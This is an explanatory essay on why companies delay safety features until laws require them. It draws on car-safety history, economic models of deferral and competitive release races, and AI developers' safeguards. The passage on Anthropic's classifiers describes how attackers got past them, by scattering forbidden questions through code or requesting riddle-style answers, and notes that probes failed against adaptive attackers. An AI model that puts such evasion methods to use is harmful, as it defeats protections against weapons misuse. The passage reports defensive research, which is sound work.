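# Why companies put off AI safety features until the law requires them

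## What it means to put off a safeguard

Companies often release AI systems without safeguards that they expect to need later. A safeguard costs money now, but the harm it would prevent is uncertain, may be years off, and may fall on people who never bought the product. Legislators sometimes require the safeguard, usually after the harm is obvious. Experts disagree about how often companies would have acted on their own and how early legislators should step in. Much of the evidence comes from the car industry, where regulators and manufacturers fought over seat belts and airbags decades ago and now argue over driving software.

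On 23 March 2018 an Apple engineer was driving to work on a California highway in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is partial driving automation (Level 2 on the industry's scale), which means it steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must watch the road at all times. Near Mountain View the car left its lane, entered the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the engineer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) that he was most likely playing a game on his phone.

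The car had no good way of detecting that. Autopilot inferred attention from the slight twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor indication of where he is looking. It registered no such force for 43 percent of the last minute, and it gave no warning. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* cites decades of research showing that people are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works, so the check on attention mattered. Cadillac was already selling a car with a small infrared camera that tracked the driver's head, but no US standard required a camera or any other kind of driver monitoring.

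The camera was one of several missing protections. A crash eleven days earlier had flattened the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived with a working cushion. Public bodies can also fail to put a safeguard in place, even when they have no competitors or launch date.

### Terms

A *safeguard* is a feature, control or practice that lowers the chance or size of harm from a product. *Deferral* means releasing a product without a safeguard that is feasible and that the maker expects to need later. A company is not deferring a safeguard if nobody can build it yet, or if the company honestly thinks it is useless. In 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the decision not to use eye tracking by calling it "ineffective", according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely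 Inadequate’ Tech*. If that was his real view, Tesla made an engineering judgment rather than deferring a safeguard. Outsiders can rarely tell at the time whether a company has deferred a safeguard or honestly rejected it.

*Safety capacity* is the equipment, staff or systems that make a safeguard possible, whether or not they are in use yet. A cabin camera is safety capacity even if the car's software doesn't use its images. Some parts of a safeguard take much longer to supply than others. Tesla changed the timing of its warnings after the crash by sending new software to cars already on the road, but software cannot add a camera to a car that lacks one. Adding a safeguard to a product already designed or in use is a *retrofit*, and its cost depends largely on the safety capacity already in place.

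A *mandate* is a legal requirement to have a safeguard, backed by penalties or a ban on sale. The *lead time* is the period between a rule's adoption and the date companies must comply. When Congress required airbags in December 1991, it gave carmakers until September 1997 to put them in every new passenger car, a lead time of nearly six years.

### Money, delay and annoyance

Of the costs of a safeguard, companies talk most about money. In the early 2000s, anti-lock brakes cost General Motors about $160 a vehicle and side airbags about $60. To save that money, the company stopped fitting both as standard on most of its models from 2003. The figures come from *Airbag Case Study for the Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a history of how US carmakers responded to airbag rules.

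Delay is harder to find in a company's accounts. A safeguard that takes three months to build or test may hold back a release by as long, and a rival may release its product first. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes firms racing to market because releasing a product before rivals brings a lasting gain in customers, data or revenue (the first-mover advantage), and because they do not bear all the losses if the product proves dangerous.

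A safeguard can annoy the people who use it. For the 1974 model year, US carmakers fitted an interlock, which was cheaper than an airbag and kept the engine from starting until the driver fastened the belt. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. According to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), Congress banned rules requiring interlocks in 1974.

A mandate reduces some of these drawbacks but not others. Parts tend to get cheaper as volumes rise, as airbags did dramatically, and delay matters less to a company when its rivals must wait too. But a mandate doesn't make a buzzer less irritating, and the people it irritates can vote against the politicians who required it.

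### The usual sequence

Disputes over safeguards often follow the same course. A company sells a new capability. Engineers know of a safeguard, but the company calls it premature. Harm accumulates, and a regulator proposes a rule. The deadline for complying moves, sometimes more than once, and the safeguard eventually becomes standard.

Carmakers put off airbags for most of three decades. In April 1971 the US Department of Transportation had just issued a rule requiring passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2* recounts how Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, went to the Oval Office that month to press President Nixon about the rule and told him that "safety has really killed all our business". The technology existed. General Motors put airbags in several thousand cars in 1973 and sold them as an option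 from 1974 to 1976, for $235 to $315, and they performed well on the road. But by the end of the decade no carmaker was producing cars with airbags.

A new rule in 1984 set quotas that rose from 10 percent of cars in the 1987 model year to all cars in 1990, but carmakers could meet them with automatic seat belts, and many did. Only the 1991 act required airbags themselves, and its last deadline, for light trucks, was September 1998. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in 2003 that 12,776 people were alive because of an airbag. Abeles and colleagues attribute the long delay to several causes besides cost, including carmakers' fear of lawsuits over airbags that misfired and the industry's belief that it could defeat the regulation.

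The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment has postponed the main duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. This extends the lead time from publication from about two years to nearly three and a half. The act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

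Some postponements are victories for companies that want to avoid the cost, but not all are. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment even though she thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks lawmakers delayed the act when they should have fixed it. Anyone who called the EU's first draft of 2021 premature also had a point. Bryan and Teodoridis note that it ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

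### A strong claim and a weak one

The complaint that companies put off safety until the law forces them has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that companies add safeguards only when the law requires them. The weak version is that they add safeguards later than would be best for everyone affected, including people who neither make nor buy the product.

Either version could be true without the other. If legislators happened to impose each safeguard at the right moment, the strong version could be true and the weak one false. Only the weak version would be true if companies always acted voluntarily but five years late.

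The strong version is false as a universal statement. No rule required anti-lock brakes in the 1990s, yet General Motors fitted them to 80 to 90 percent of its cars from 1994 to 2001, and European makers fitted them to nearly all of the cars they sold in the United States. Abeles and colleagues found that traction control, which stops wheels from spinning on snowy or wet roads, spread through consumer demand alone. Whether the strong version holds for some kinds of safeguard, and which, remains open. Evidence for it would be adoption that stays near zero until a mandate and then jumps, or a company that fits a safeguard only where the law requires it. Tesla is a small example of the second. It told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met a United Nations rule requiring a warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel, while at the time of the Mountain View crash an American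 driver could in some conditions go three minutes without a warning.

It would count against the strong version if companies adopted safeguards when no rule required them and none was in prospect. The second condition is harder to establish. No law required side airbags when carmakers began to install them, but the side-impact crash tests were getting stricter and regulators could have acted if the industry had not, so it is unclear whether the carmakers' decision was voluntary. The same doubt applies to their later pledge to fit automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

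The weak version is harder to establish because it compares when a company added the safeguard with when it should have. To determine the second date, one has to show that by then the safeguard was feasible, worked in ordinary use, and prevented enough harm to outweigh the expense, delay and annoyance it caused. If a rival was already selling the safeguard, it was feasible, but it may not have met the other two conditions. Evidence that early versions of the safeguard injured people, or that companies adopted it at about the time its price fell enough to justify it, would count against the weak version.

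Cost estimates made while a safeguard is in dispute are unreliable. In the airbag dispute, the industry tended to forecast costs that were too high, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs, while government and advocacy groups often guessed too low. Abeles and colleagues trusted later studies more, because those studies took real airbag systems apart and priced them.

So the fact that a product lacked a safeguard supports neither version. The safeguard may not have worked. Ford fits driver monitoring to cars with BlueCruise, its hands-free system, but after two fatal crashes the NTSB found that the monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", as Collision Repair Mag reported. Or the safeguard may have worked but had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits, which is roughly how American drivers judged the interlock. Accident investigators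 also see a biased sample, because they examine the trips on which a weak check failed and never the ones on which it was enough.

### Who can change the decision

Buyers can push companies to add a safeguard before the law requires it, if they are willing to pay for it. One industry official said that 85 percent of customers value safety features highly but only 15 percent will pay for them. Insurers can offer drivers a discount or bonus for choosing a safer car. In 1973 Allstate offered drivers who bought an airbag 30 percent off medical and injury cover, with little effect, and by 1988 USAA was paying its policyholders a $300 bonus for buying one. Organisations that crash-test and rate cars can show buyers differences in safety that they couldn't see for themselves. Courts can order companies to pay damages. People hurt in cars without airbags sued the makers for leaving them out, and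 many won settlements in the lower courts before the US Supreme Court ruled out such claims in 2000.

Pressure from rivals may work faster than any of these. After Chrysler and Ford committed to airbags, General Motors followed, even though its president worried about the cost. The three companies sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. A mandate for passive restraints was in force by then, so competition was not the only cause.

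Legislators and regulators can compel companies to act, but other public bodies can only ask. The NTSB has no enforcement powers, according to Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech*. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to monitor drivers better, and by 2020 only Tesla had not officially responded. NHTSA has the power to act but preferred to wait for evidence of a defect, an approach the NTSB called "misguided" because it "essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur". The argument has continued, and Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter a congressman sent about 43 videos of drivers apparently asleep, three years after Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve their checks on driver attention.

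Much the same parties are involved when the company is a *frontier developer*, one that trains AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without the developer's permission or supervision. Protecting those files is a safeguard in the same sense as a camera in a car. A driver can see whether there is a camera above the steering wheel, but a chatbot's customers cannot tell how well its developer guards the weights, and the people harmed by a theft might never have used the chatbot.

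## How a company decides when to add a safeguard

A company that expects to need a safeguard still has to choose when to pay for it. Economists treat the safeguard as an investment and compare the cost of adding it now with the cost of adding it later, both in today's money.

### Paying now or paying later

A payment due in three years costs a company less than the same payment due today, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it can earn 10 percent a year, it needs only 100 now to cover a payment of 110 next year. Economists call the 100 the present value of that payment, and they call the calculation discounting.

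Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build into a product now, or $40 million to retrofit in three years (these figures are invented). At a 10 percent discount rate, the retrofit has a present value of 40 ÷ 1.1³, or $30.05 million. A company that knew it would have to retrofit would build the safeguard now, but companies usually don't know. Waiting has the lower expected cost unless the chance of a requirement exceeds 10 ÷ 30.05, or about 33 percent. If a company puts that chance at 10 percent, its expected cost of waiting is about $3 million, which is $7 million less than the cost of building the safeguard now.

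Putting off such a safeguard isn't careless. A company that put off ten unrelated safeguards of this kind would, on average, pay for one retrofit with a present value of 30 instead of spending 100.

The answer depends heavily on how much more the retrofit costs. If it cost less than 13.31, its present value would be below 10, and the company would wait even if it were certain of the requirement. A software update often costs less than that, but adding a missing camera costs more. The company therefore has good financial reason to install hardware early and put off writing the software.

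The company's calculation omits harm to other people. Suppose that without the safeguard the product does an average of 4 a year in harm to other people, who get no compensation. This harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so is not included in the price. Its present value over three years is 4/1.1 + 4/1.1² + 4/1.1³, or 9.95. Waiting therefore costs society 3.0 plus 9.95, or 12.95, which is more than the 10 it saves, but the company is still 7.0 better off by waiting.

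If anything, 12.95 is too low. It leaves out any harm after three years, although there is a 90 percent chance that no requirement arrives then and the harm continues. But if the harm were only 2 a year, waiting three years would be cheaper for everyone combined. An externality doesn't by itself show that a company waited too long, so someone has to estimate its size. Courts can make the company bear some of the 4 by awarding damages, though the law limits how much.

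### Why a certain deadline may not help

If a rule with a firm date covers products already sold, the company adds the safeguard at once, because doing so costs 10 today, while a later retrofit is certain and has a present cost of 30.05. If the rule exempts those products, the company needs no retrofit and can add the safeguard at the next redesign, when engineers are changing the surrounding parts anyway. If that costs 8 in three years, the present cost is 6.0, so the company waits even though it knows the requirement is coming.

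The company also has reason to wait until the last moment. Adding the safeguard costs 8, which is 7.3 in today's money if the company waits one year and 6.6 if it waits two. With six years to comply, about what American carmakers got for airbags, the cost in today's money falls to 4.5.

Legislators have a decent reason to exempt products already sold, since in this example a retrofit costs five times as much as a redesign. The 1991 airbag law applied to new cars, and few people would have wanted it to cover every old car. But the exemption removes the one cost that would have made the company act early. It also prolongs the harm, because the products sold in those three years never get the safeguard and may stay in use long after the deadline.

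### What a company can learn by waiting

While it waits, a company may find out whether the safeguard works, or whether the rule is really coming, and that gives it another reason to hold off. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that a company that cannot get its money back may do best to postpone even an investment that looks profitable today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their argument, which also applies to safeguards, using the example of a factory whose product will be worth either more or less next year.

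Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and has an even chance of working. If it works, it will save the company 32, valued at the date of installation. If it doesn't, it will save nothing. Installing it now is therefore worth 16 − 10, or 6 on average. But if a year of other people's experience would show whether it works, the company could wait and spend the 10 only if the safeguard turned out to work. Half the time it would gain 22 and half the time nothing, an average of 11 in a year's time. That is worth 10 today, which is 4 more than installing the safeguard now, even though installing it now would be profitable on average.

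The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says in its account of cost-benefit analysis that waiting brings this kind of gain only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and more information is on its way. The company would gain nothing from the option to wait if it could get its 10 back, or if it would learn nothing in another year.

Twenty years before Dixit and Pindyck's book, environmental economists had used the same reasoning to defend leaving things alone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that somebody might develop. An owner who preserves it this year can still build next year, after learning more about what the land is worth in each state. An owner who builds has no choice left. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. In simplified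 notation it is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the future benefits of preserved and developed land, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. In the first term the owner learns and then chooses. In the second the owner has to choose before learning. The difference is never negative, because on average a better-informed choice cannot turn out worse, and the result doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

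Fisher argued in 1997 that the two theories were formally equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that the land is preserved, from Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which is the net value of waiting. In the safeguard example, learning is worth 4.55, but delaying a gain of 6 by a year reduces its value by 0.55, so the net value of waiting is 4. A company that truthfully says it would learn something by waiting may still be wrong to wait, because the delay can lose more value than the learning adds.

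The theories lead to opposite conclusions about safeguards because they treat different steps as irreversible. Paying for a safeguard is irreversible if the company can't recover the money, while releasing the product without one is irreversible if someone dies or if nobody can add the safeguard later at an affordable cost. Suppose that in the example, installation next year costs 40 instead, because the product is already on sale. A company that waits and learns that the safeguard works will still not install it, because it would pay 40 to save 32. Waiting is then worth nothing, and installing today is still worth 6.

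Safety capacity can make the option to wait worthwhile. Suppose that by spending 3 now on wiring and a mounting, the company can keep next year's installation at 10 instead of 40. Waiting then brings its full benefit of 10, less the 3 spent, for a net 7, which is better than installing now or doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, includes a similar middle course, in which a company pays a limited sum for a pilot and learns from it before committing. The paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a later decision counts as an option only if the right to make it is credible, the possible loss is bounded, and there is a real choice to come. A company that says it will add a safeguard later may well fail to meet the condition that losses be bounded, particularly when other people would bear them.

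### The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers

A company can have sound reasons to wait before adding a safeguard. The price may fall, other companies may show how to implement it, or nobody may yet know what works. Anthropic has published figures on one safeguard at two dates, a year apart, which can be used to check all three reasons.

The safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's main model, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around the training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version with one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 percent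 of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a system that needed much less computing. Attackers had been beating the old design by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent on their own. The team first tried a single classifier that read both sides of the exchange, which caught more of these attacks but needed 50 percent more computing. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already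 computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computing and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic on for a closer check.

| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious breaches per thousand attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
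| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system's overhead is roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4, one of its large models. This is close to the expected figure, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent.

The other improvements are less certain than the saving. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries from the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the old design in the table, which refused 0.073 percent. The final breach rate is based on a single serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, all in Anthropic's own testing programme.

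On computing cost alone, a company that waited until after 2025 to add a safeguard would have done well. But the fall in costs wasn't automatic. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which compares several other defences, found that some still add heavily to running costs, especially those that make a model generate more text. Anthropic's costs fell because its staff and hired testers attacked the first version of its safeguard, found out how it failed and built another. Costs would have been unlikely to fall if every company had waited for them to.

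Anthropic made much the same argument when it switched the classifiers on. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had not decided whether the model had reached the capability threshold at which its own policy calls for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before it needed the protections and to start refining them. Anthropic also kept the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

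That right considerably weakens the case for waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's argument applies to money that a company cannot recover, and most of the cost of a classifier is computing, which the company stops paying for when it turns the classifier off or swaps in a cheaper one. By starting early, Anthropic accepted higher bills for a time, but it did not commit itself to the expensive design as a carmaker might by tooling up a factory for the wrong camera.

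Companies that add a safeguard later can learn from those that went first. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, drew on Anthropic's published work to build probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini. Whether or not Google meant to wait, it benefited from Anthropic's experiments. The probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them, so there is still doubt about what works.

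People also remain exposed to hazards while a company waits to learn more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when to pause AI development, allows that safety research may become more productive as models improve, which favours doing it later. But later research cannot reduce the hazards people faced before it was done.

Safeguards can also annoy users even when computing is cheap. When Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to an older model. Users complained that harmless requests were setting off the safeguards, sometimes in the middle of a task. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what to block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company said it had cut these blocks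 by about 85 percent. Waiting for someone else to write the rules would have spared customers some irritation. But Anthropic's tests had found that the model could give real help to someone trying to make biological weapons, so releasing it without a safeguard in the meantime would have risked providing that help.

### What managers can count

Managers may give the next three years less weight than this calculation assumes. A manager under pressure for quick returns might in effect discount the future at 30 percent a year instead of 10. The retrofit cost of 40 would then have a present value of 18.2, and the safeguard would be worth adding now only if the chance of a requirement exceeded 55 percent, rather than 33. A manager who expects to be in another job within three years may ignore the retrofit cost altogether. This example illustrates the effect of a short horizon but is not evidence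 of how many managers have one.

A safeguard's cost is easier to measure than its benefit, and this problem is hard to fix. General Motors knew how much anti-lock brakes added to the cost of each vehicle, but it did not know which drivers would have crashed without them. The government could estimate how many lives airbags had saved only after millions of cars had been on the road for years.

When accidents are rare, a single company may never find out whether a safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is an excellent result. Over ten years, a company without the safeguard has an 82 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and a company with it has a 90 percent chance. Usually neither company will have a disaster, and the manager who left the safeguard out will appear to have saved money without doing any harm.

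Anthropic has the same difficulty with its classifiers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that they come close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models and reduce the company's margins. (The estimate of 1 percent was for the new system on a large model. A classifier takes a bigger share of the running cost of a small model, which may explain the gap.) He has no comparable figure for the benefit. He argues that a biological attack could kill millions, but concedes that few people may want to carry one out and that many of those might lack the patience. He says Anthropic pays for the classifiers because it feels this is right. Nothing requires Anthropic or any other company to keep them, and he worries that rivals will drop theirs to save money.

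Better measurement only partly helps a company decide whether to add a safeguard. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess each conversation for potential harm just after replying, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. An engineer can use these figures to choose between monitors, but a manager weighing the monitor's cost against its benefit would also need to know how many of the flagged conversations would have led to harm, and how much.

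## What competition does to the decision

A company with a rival has to consider both what a safeguard costs and whether customers will leave for a competitor that omits it. A monopolist does not face that second risk, so it may pay for a safeguard that a company with a rival would leave out.

Suppose two companies sell similar products, and each must decide whether to add a safeguard. If both add it, each earns 8. If both skip it, each earns 7, because accidents put some buyers off the product altogether. If only one skips it, that company releases sooner, charges less and earns 11, while the other earns 4. (The figures are invented.)

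| What the company earns | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company adds the safeguard | 8 | 4 |
| Company skips it | 11 | 7 |

Skipping the feature earns a company 3 more whatever its rival does. It earns 11 rather than 8 if the rival adds the feature, and 7 rather than 4 if the rival skips it. So both companies skip it and earn 7 each, when they would have earned 8 each if both had added it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has to be reckless or short-sighted for this to happen, because an executive who understands the whole table will still skip the feature.

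A rule changes the result if it imposes a penalty of more than 3 for skipping the safeguard. Both companies then add it, earn 8 and never pay the penalty. If inspectors catch only a quarter of offenders, the penalty has to exceed 12. Each company earns 1 more than it would without the rule, so it may sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard that it won't add alone. But the rule has to bind both companies. If one company obeys and a foreign rival does not, the company that obeys earns 4, less than the 7 it would earn with no rule.

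Buyers can have the same effect as a rule. Suppose that when only one company skips the safeguard, some of its customers, worth 4 in total, move to the other company. Skipping alone now earns 7 and adding the safeguard alone earns 8, so both companies add it. If those customers were worth less than 3, both would still skip. Buyers who cannot tell which company skipped won't move.

The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which can make skipping the safeguard a bad outcome even when the companies are content with it. If adding the safeguard together earned them 6 each instead of 8, they would prefer to skip it together. Cooperation between the companies would not solve the problem in that case, because competition would not be the cause.

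### Release now or keep testing

In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci derive payoffs like these from a model of when to release an AI system. The safeguard in their model is waiting, which gives a company time to test its system before selling it.

The model has two periods, and a company can release its system in the first, in the second or never. The system may be unsafe, in which case releasing it causes a catastrophe. The company pays for part of the harm and other people bear the rest. A company that waits spends the first period testing. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If the company releases the system in the first period, everyone knows by the end of that period whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage.

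Partial liability is not necessarily a fault, because the company receives only part of the benefit too. Choi and colleagues show that a company without rivals picks the best date for society if its liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is what consumers gain from a safe system, both measured against the company's profit from one. If consumers gain as much as the company earns, it should pay for half the harm. If it pays for less than that, it is too willing to release early.

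With a second company in the model, the two split the market if they release together. If one releases first and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other follows. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to the data that early users supply, the cost of switching, and the help that a good model gives in building the next one. They also assume that if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too, because developers build their systems in similar ways.

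To isolate the effect of competition, the analysis compares what the two companies do with what they would do if they chose their release dates together to maximize their total earnings. It focuses on cases where a first-period release loses money on average in that period, since otherwise companies deciding together would release at once anyway.

Take the simplest case, in which the test always finds the danger. Releasing early then teaches the companies nothing that testing would not, so together they would wait. Separately, each compares an expected loss with an expected gain:

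loss from releasing now = p × L − (1 − p)

gain from being first = w × s × (k − ½)

Here p is the chance that a system is unsafe, L is the liability, w is the weight of the second period relative to the first, s is the chance that both systems are safe, and k is the share of the market that the first company keeps. A safe system earns a monopolist 1 in each period. If the gain exceeds the loss, both companies release at once. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. In between, each company does what it expects its rival to do. The lower threshold is half the loss because two companies that release together split the market, and with it the expected loss.

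In one example, a system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and all periods count equally. A safe system earns a monopolist 100 per period, and liability is also 100. The expected loss is then 10, and the result depends on how much of the market the first company keeps.

| Share the first company keeps | Each, if both wait | Each, if both release | Releasing alone | Waiting alone | Result |
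|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.4 | Both wait |
| 70% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 22.2 | Both wait or both release |
| 90% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 15.6 | Both release |

At 90 percent the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. At 70 percent the companies release for fear of missing out. A company that releases alone earns 25.2, less than the 28.7 it would earn if both waited. But if it expects its rival to release, it does better to release too, earning 23.7 instead of 22.2. If each could convince the other that it would wait, both would wait. At 90 percent such assurances would not work, because each company would gain by breaking its word.

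(A 55 percent chance of catastrophe is very high. The example needs it because liability is only as large as one period's profit. If liability were ten times as large, the pair would prefer to wait whenever the chance exceeded 1 in 11.)

Companies are more likely to race when their systems are similar. A head start is valuable only if a rival later arrives with a safe system, and when risks are correlated, a company whose own system is safe will probably face such a rival. In the example, if the first company keeps 75 percent of the market, the gain from being first rises from 5.1 with no correlation to 11.3 with perfect correlation. The higher gain exceeds the expected loss of 10, so both companies release at once.

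When tests are less reliable, the companies may make the opposite mistake and wait too long. Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. There is a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe, the test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the first company to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If both companies release, each expects to earn 10. If both wait, each expects 9.2. If only one releases, it expects 4, while its rival expects 16 because it learns from the release whether its own system is safe. So both wait, although each would expect to earn more if the other released first.

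The companies' reluctance to release first is a mistake from their own point of view, but it can protect everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither company releases in the first period, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

The mistake companies can make depends on how likely their systems are to be unsafe. If liability equals one period's profit and the first company to release keeps 75 percent of the market, the companies may race when the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50 and 60 percent, and may wait for each other when it is between 60 and 73 percent. Above 73 percent, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. These ranges assume that companies avoid races driven by fear of missing out, which can occur in either of the first two ranges. A company has most reason to wait and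 watch when it would learn more from its rival's experience than from its own test. If its own test is more informative, a rival's release makes it more eager to release.

The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system. That is true of a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but not of a system whose weights have been published or stolen.

### When safer products win customers

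Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. The model occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency is fined or loses reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

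An agency that spends more on safety has fewer accidents and therefore lower costs, so it can sell more. Some of the extra sales come from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. For example, if the agencies' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies train on about 15 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry, and five agencies on about 53 percent more.

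Competing agencies may provide more safety than the industry would like and still provide too little. Tsoy also calculates the level of safety that is best for the industry and its customers combined. Two competing agencies always fall short of it, and five exceed it only if their products are fairly similar. Even this calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

Adding competitors does not reliably improve safety. As the number of agencies grows, each earns less and has less reason to invest. The developer has more reason to invest, because its work benefits every agency at once, but total investment starts to rise only when there are many agencies. Tsoy's main finding compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, and people could easily misread it as an argument for more competitors.

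The developer may well invest too little in safety. In the main version of the economic model, it suffers no direct loss from accidents and profits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each agency. Those fees give it only part of the value it creates, so the agencies together may be willing to pay for more safety than it supplies. A minimum standard for the developer's AI model would help, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

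Tsoy reaches a different answer from Choi and colleagues mainly because they study different safeguards. Choi and colleagues study delaying a release, which loses a company market share, and they leave out spending on safety. Tsoy studies training data, which costs money but doesn't hold up a release. The accidents they consider also differ. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, which a company may never see. A travel agency, by contrast, regularly sees its chatbot's mistakes and pays for them, so it can work out what a safer chatbot is worth.

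The two papers also differ in where competition occurs. Tsoy's model has only one developer, so developers cannot race each other. He argues in an appendix that several developers would invest the same amounts if switching between them is costly, but those developers still do not choose when to release. His model is the better guide to whether a bank's chatbot will give reliable advice, while Choi and colleagues' model is the better guide to whether a frontier developer will hold back a dangerous system for six months.

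Together, the models suggest that competition does little to discourage cheap safeguards against mistakes that customers notice, but much more to discourage safeguards that take months and protect people who aren't customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their safeguards depend on what their rivals do, which allows a rough test of this.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

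Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy originally tied specific safeguards to capability thresholds, and the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of that promise.

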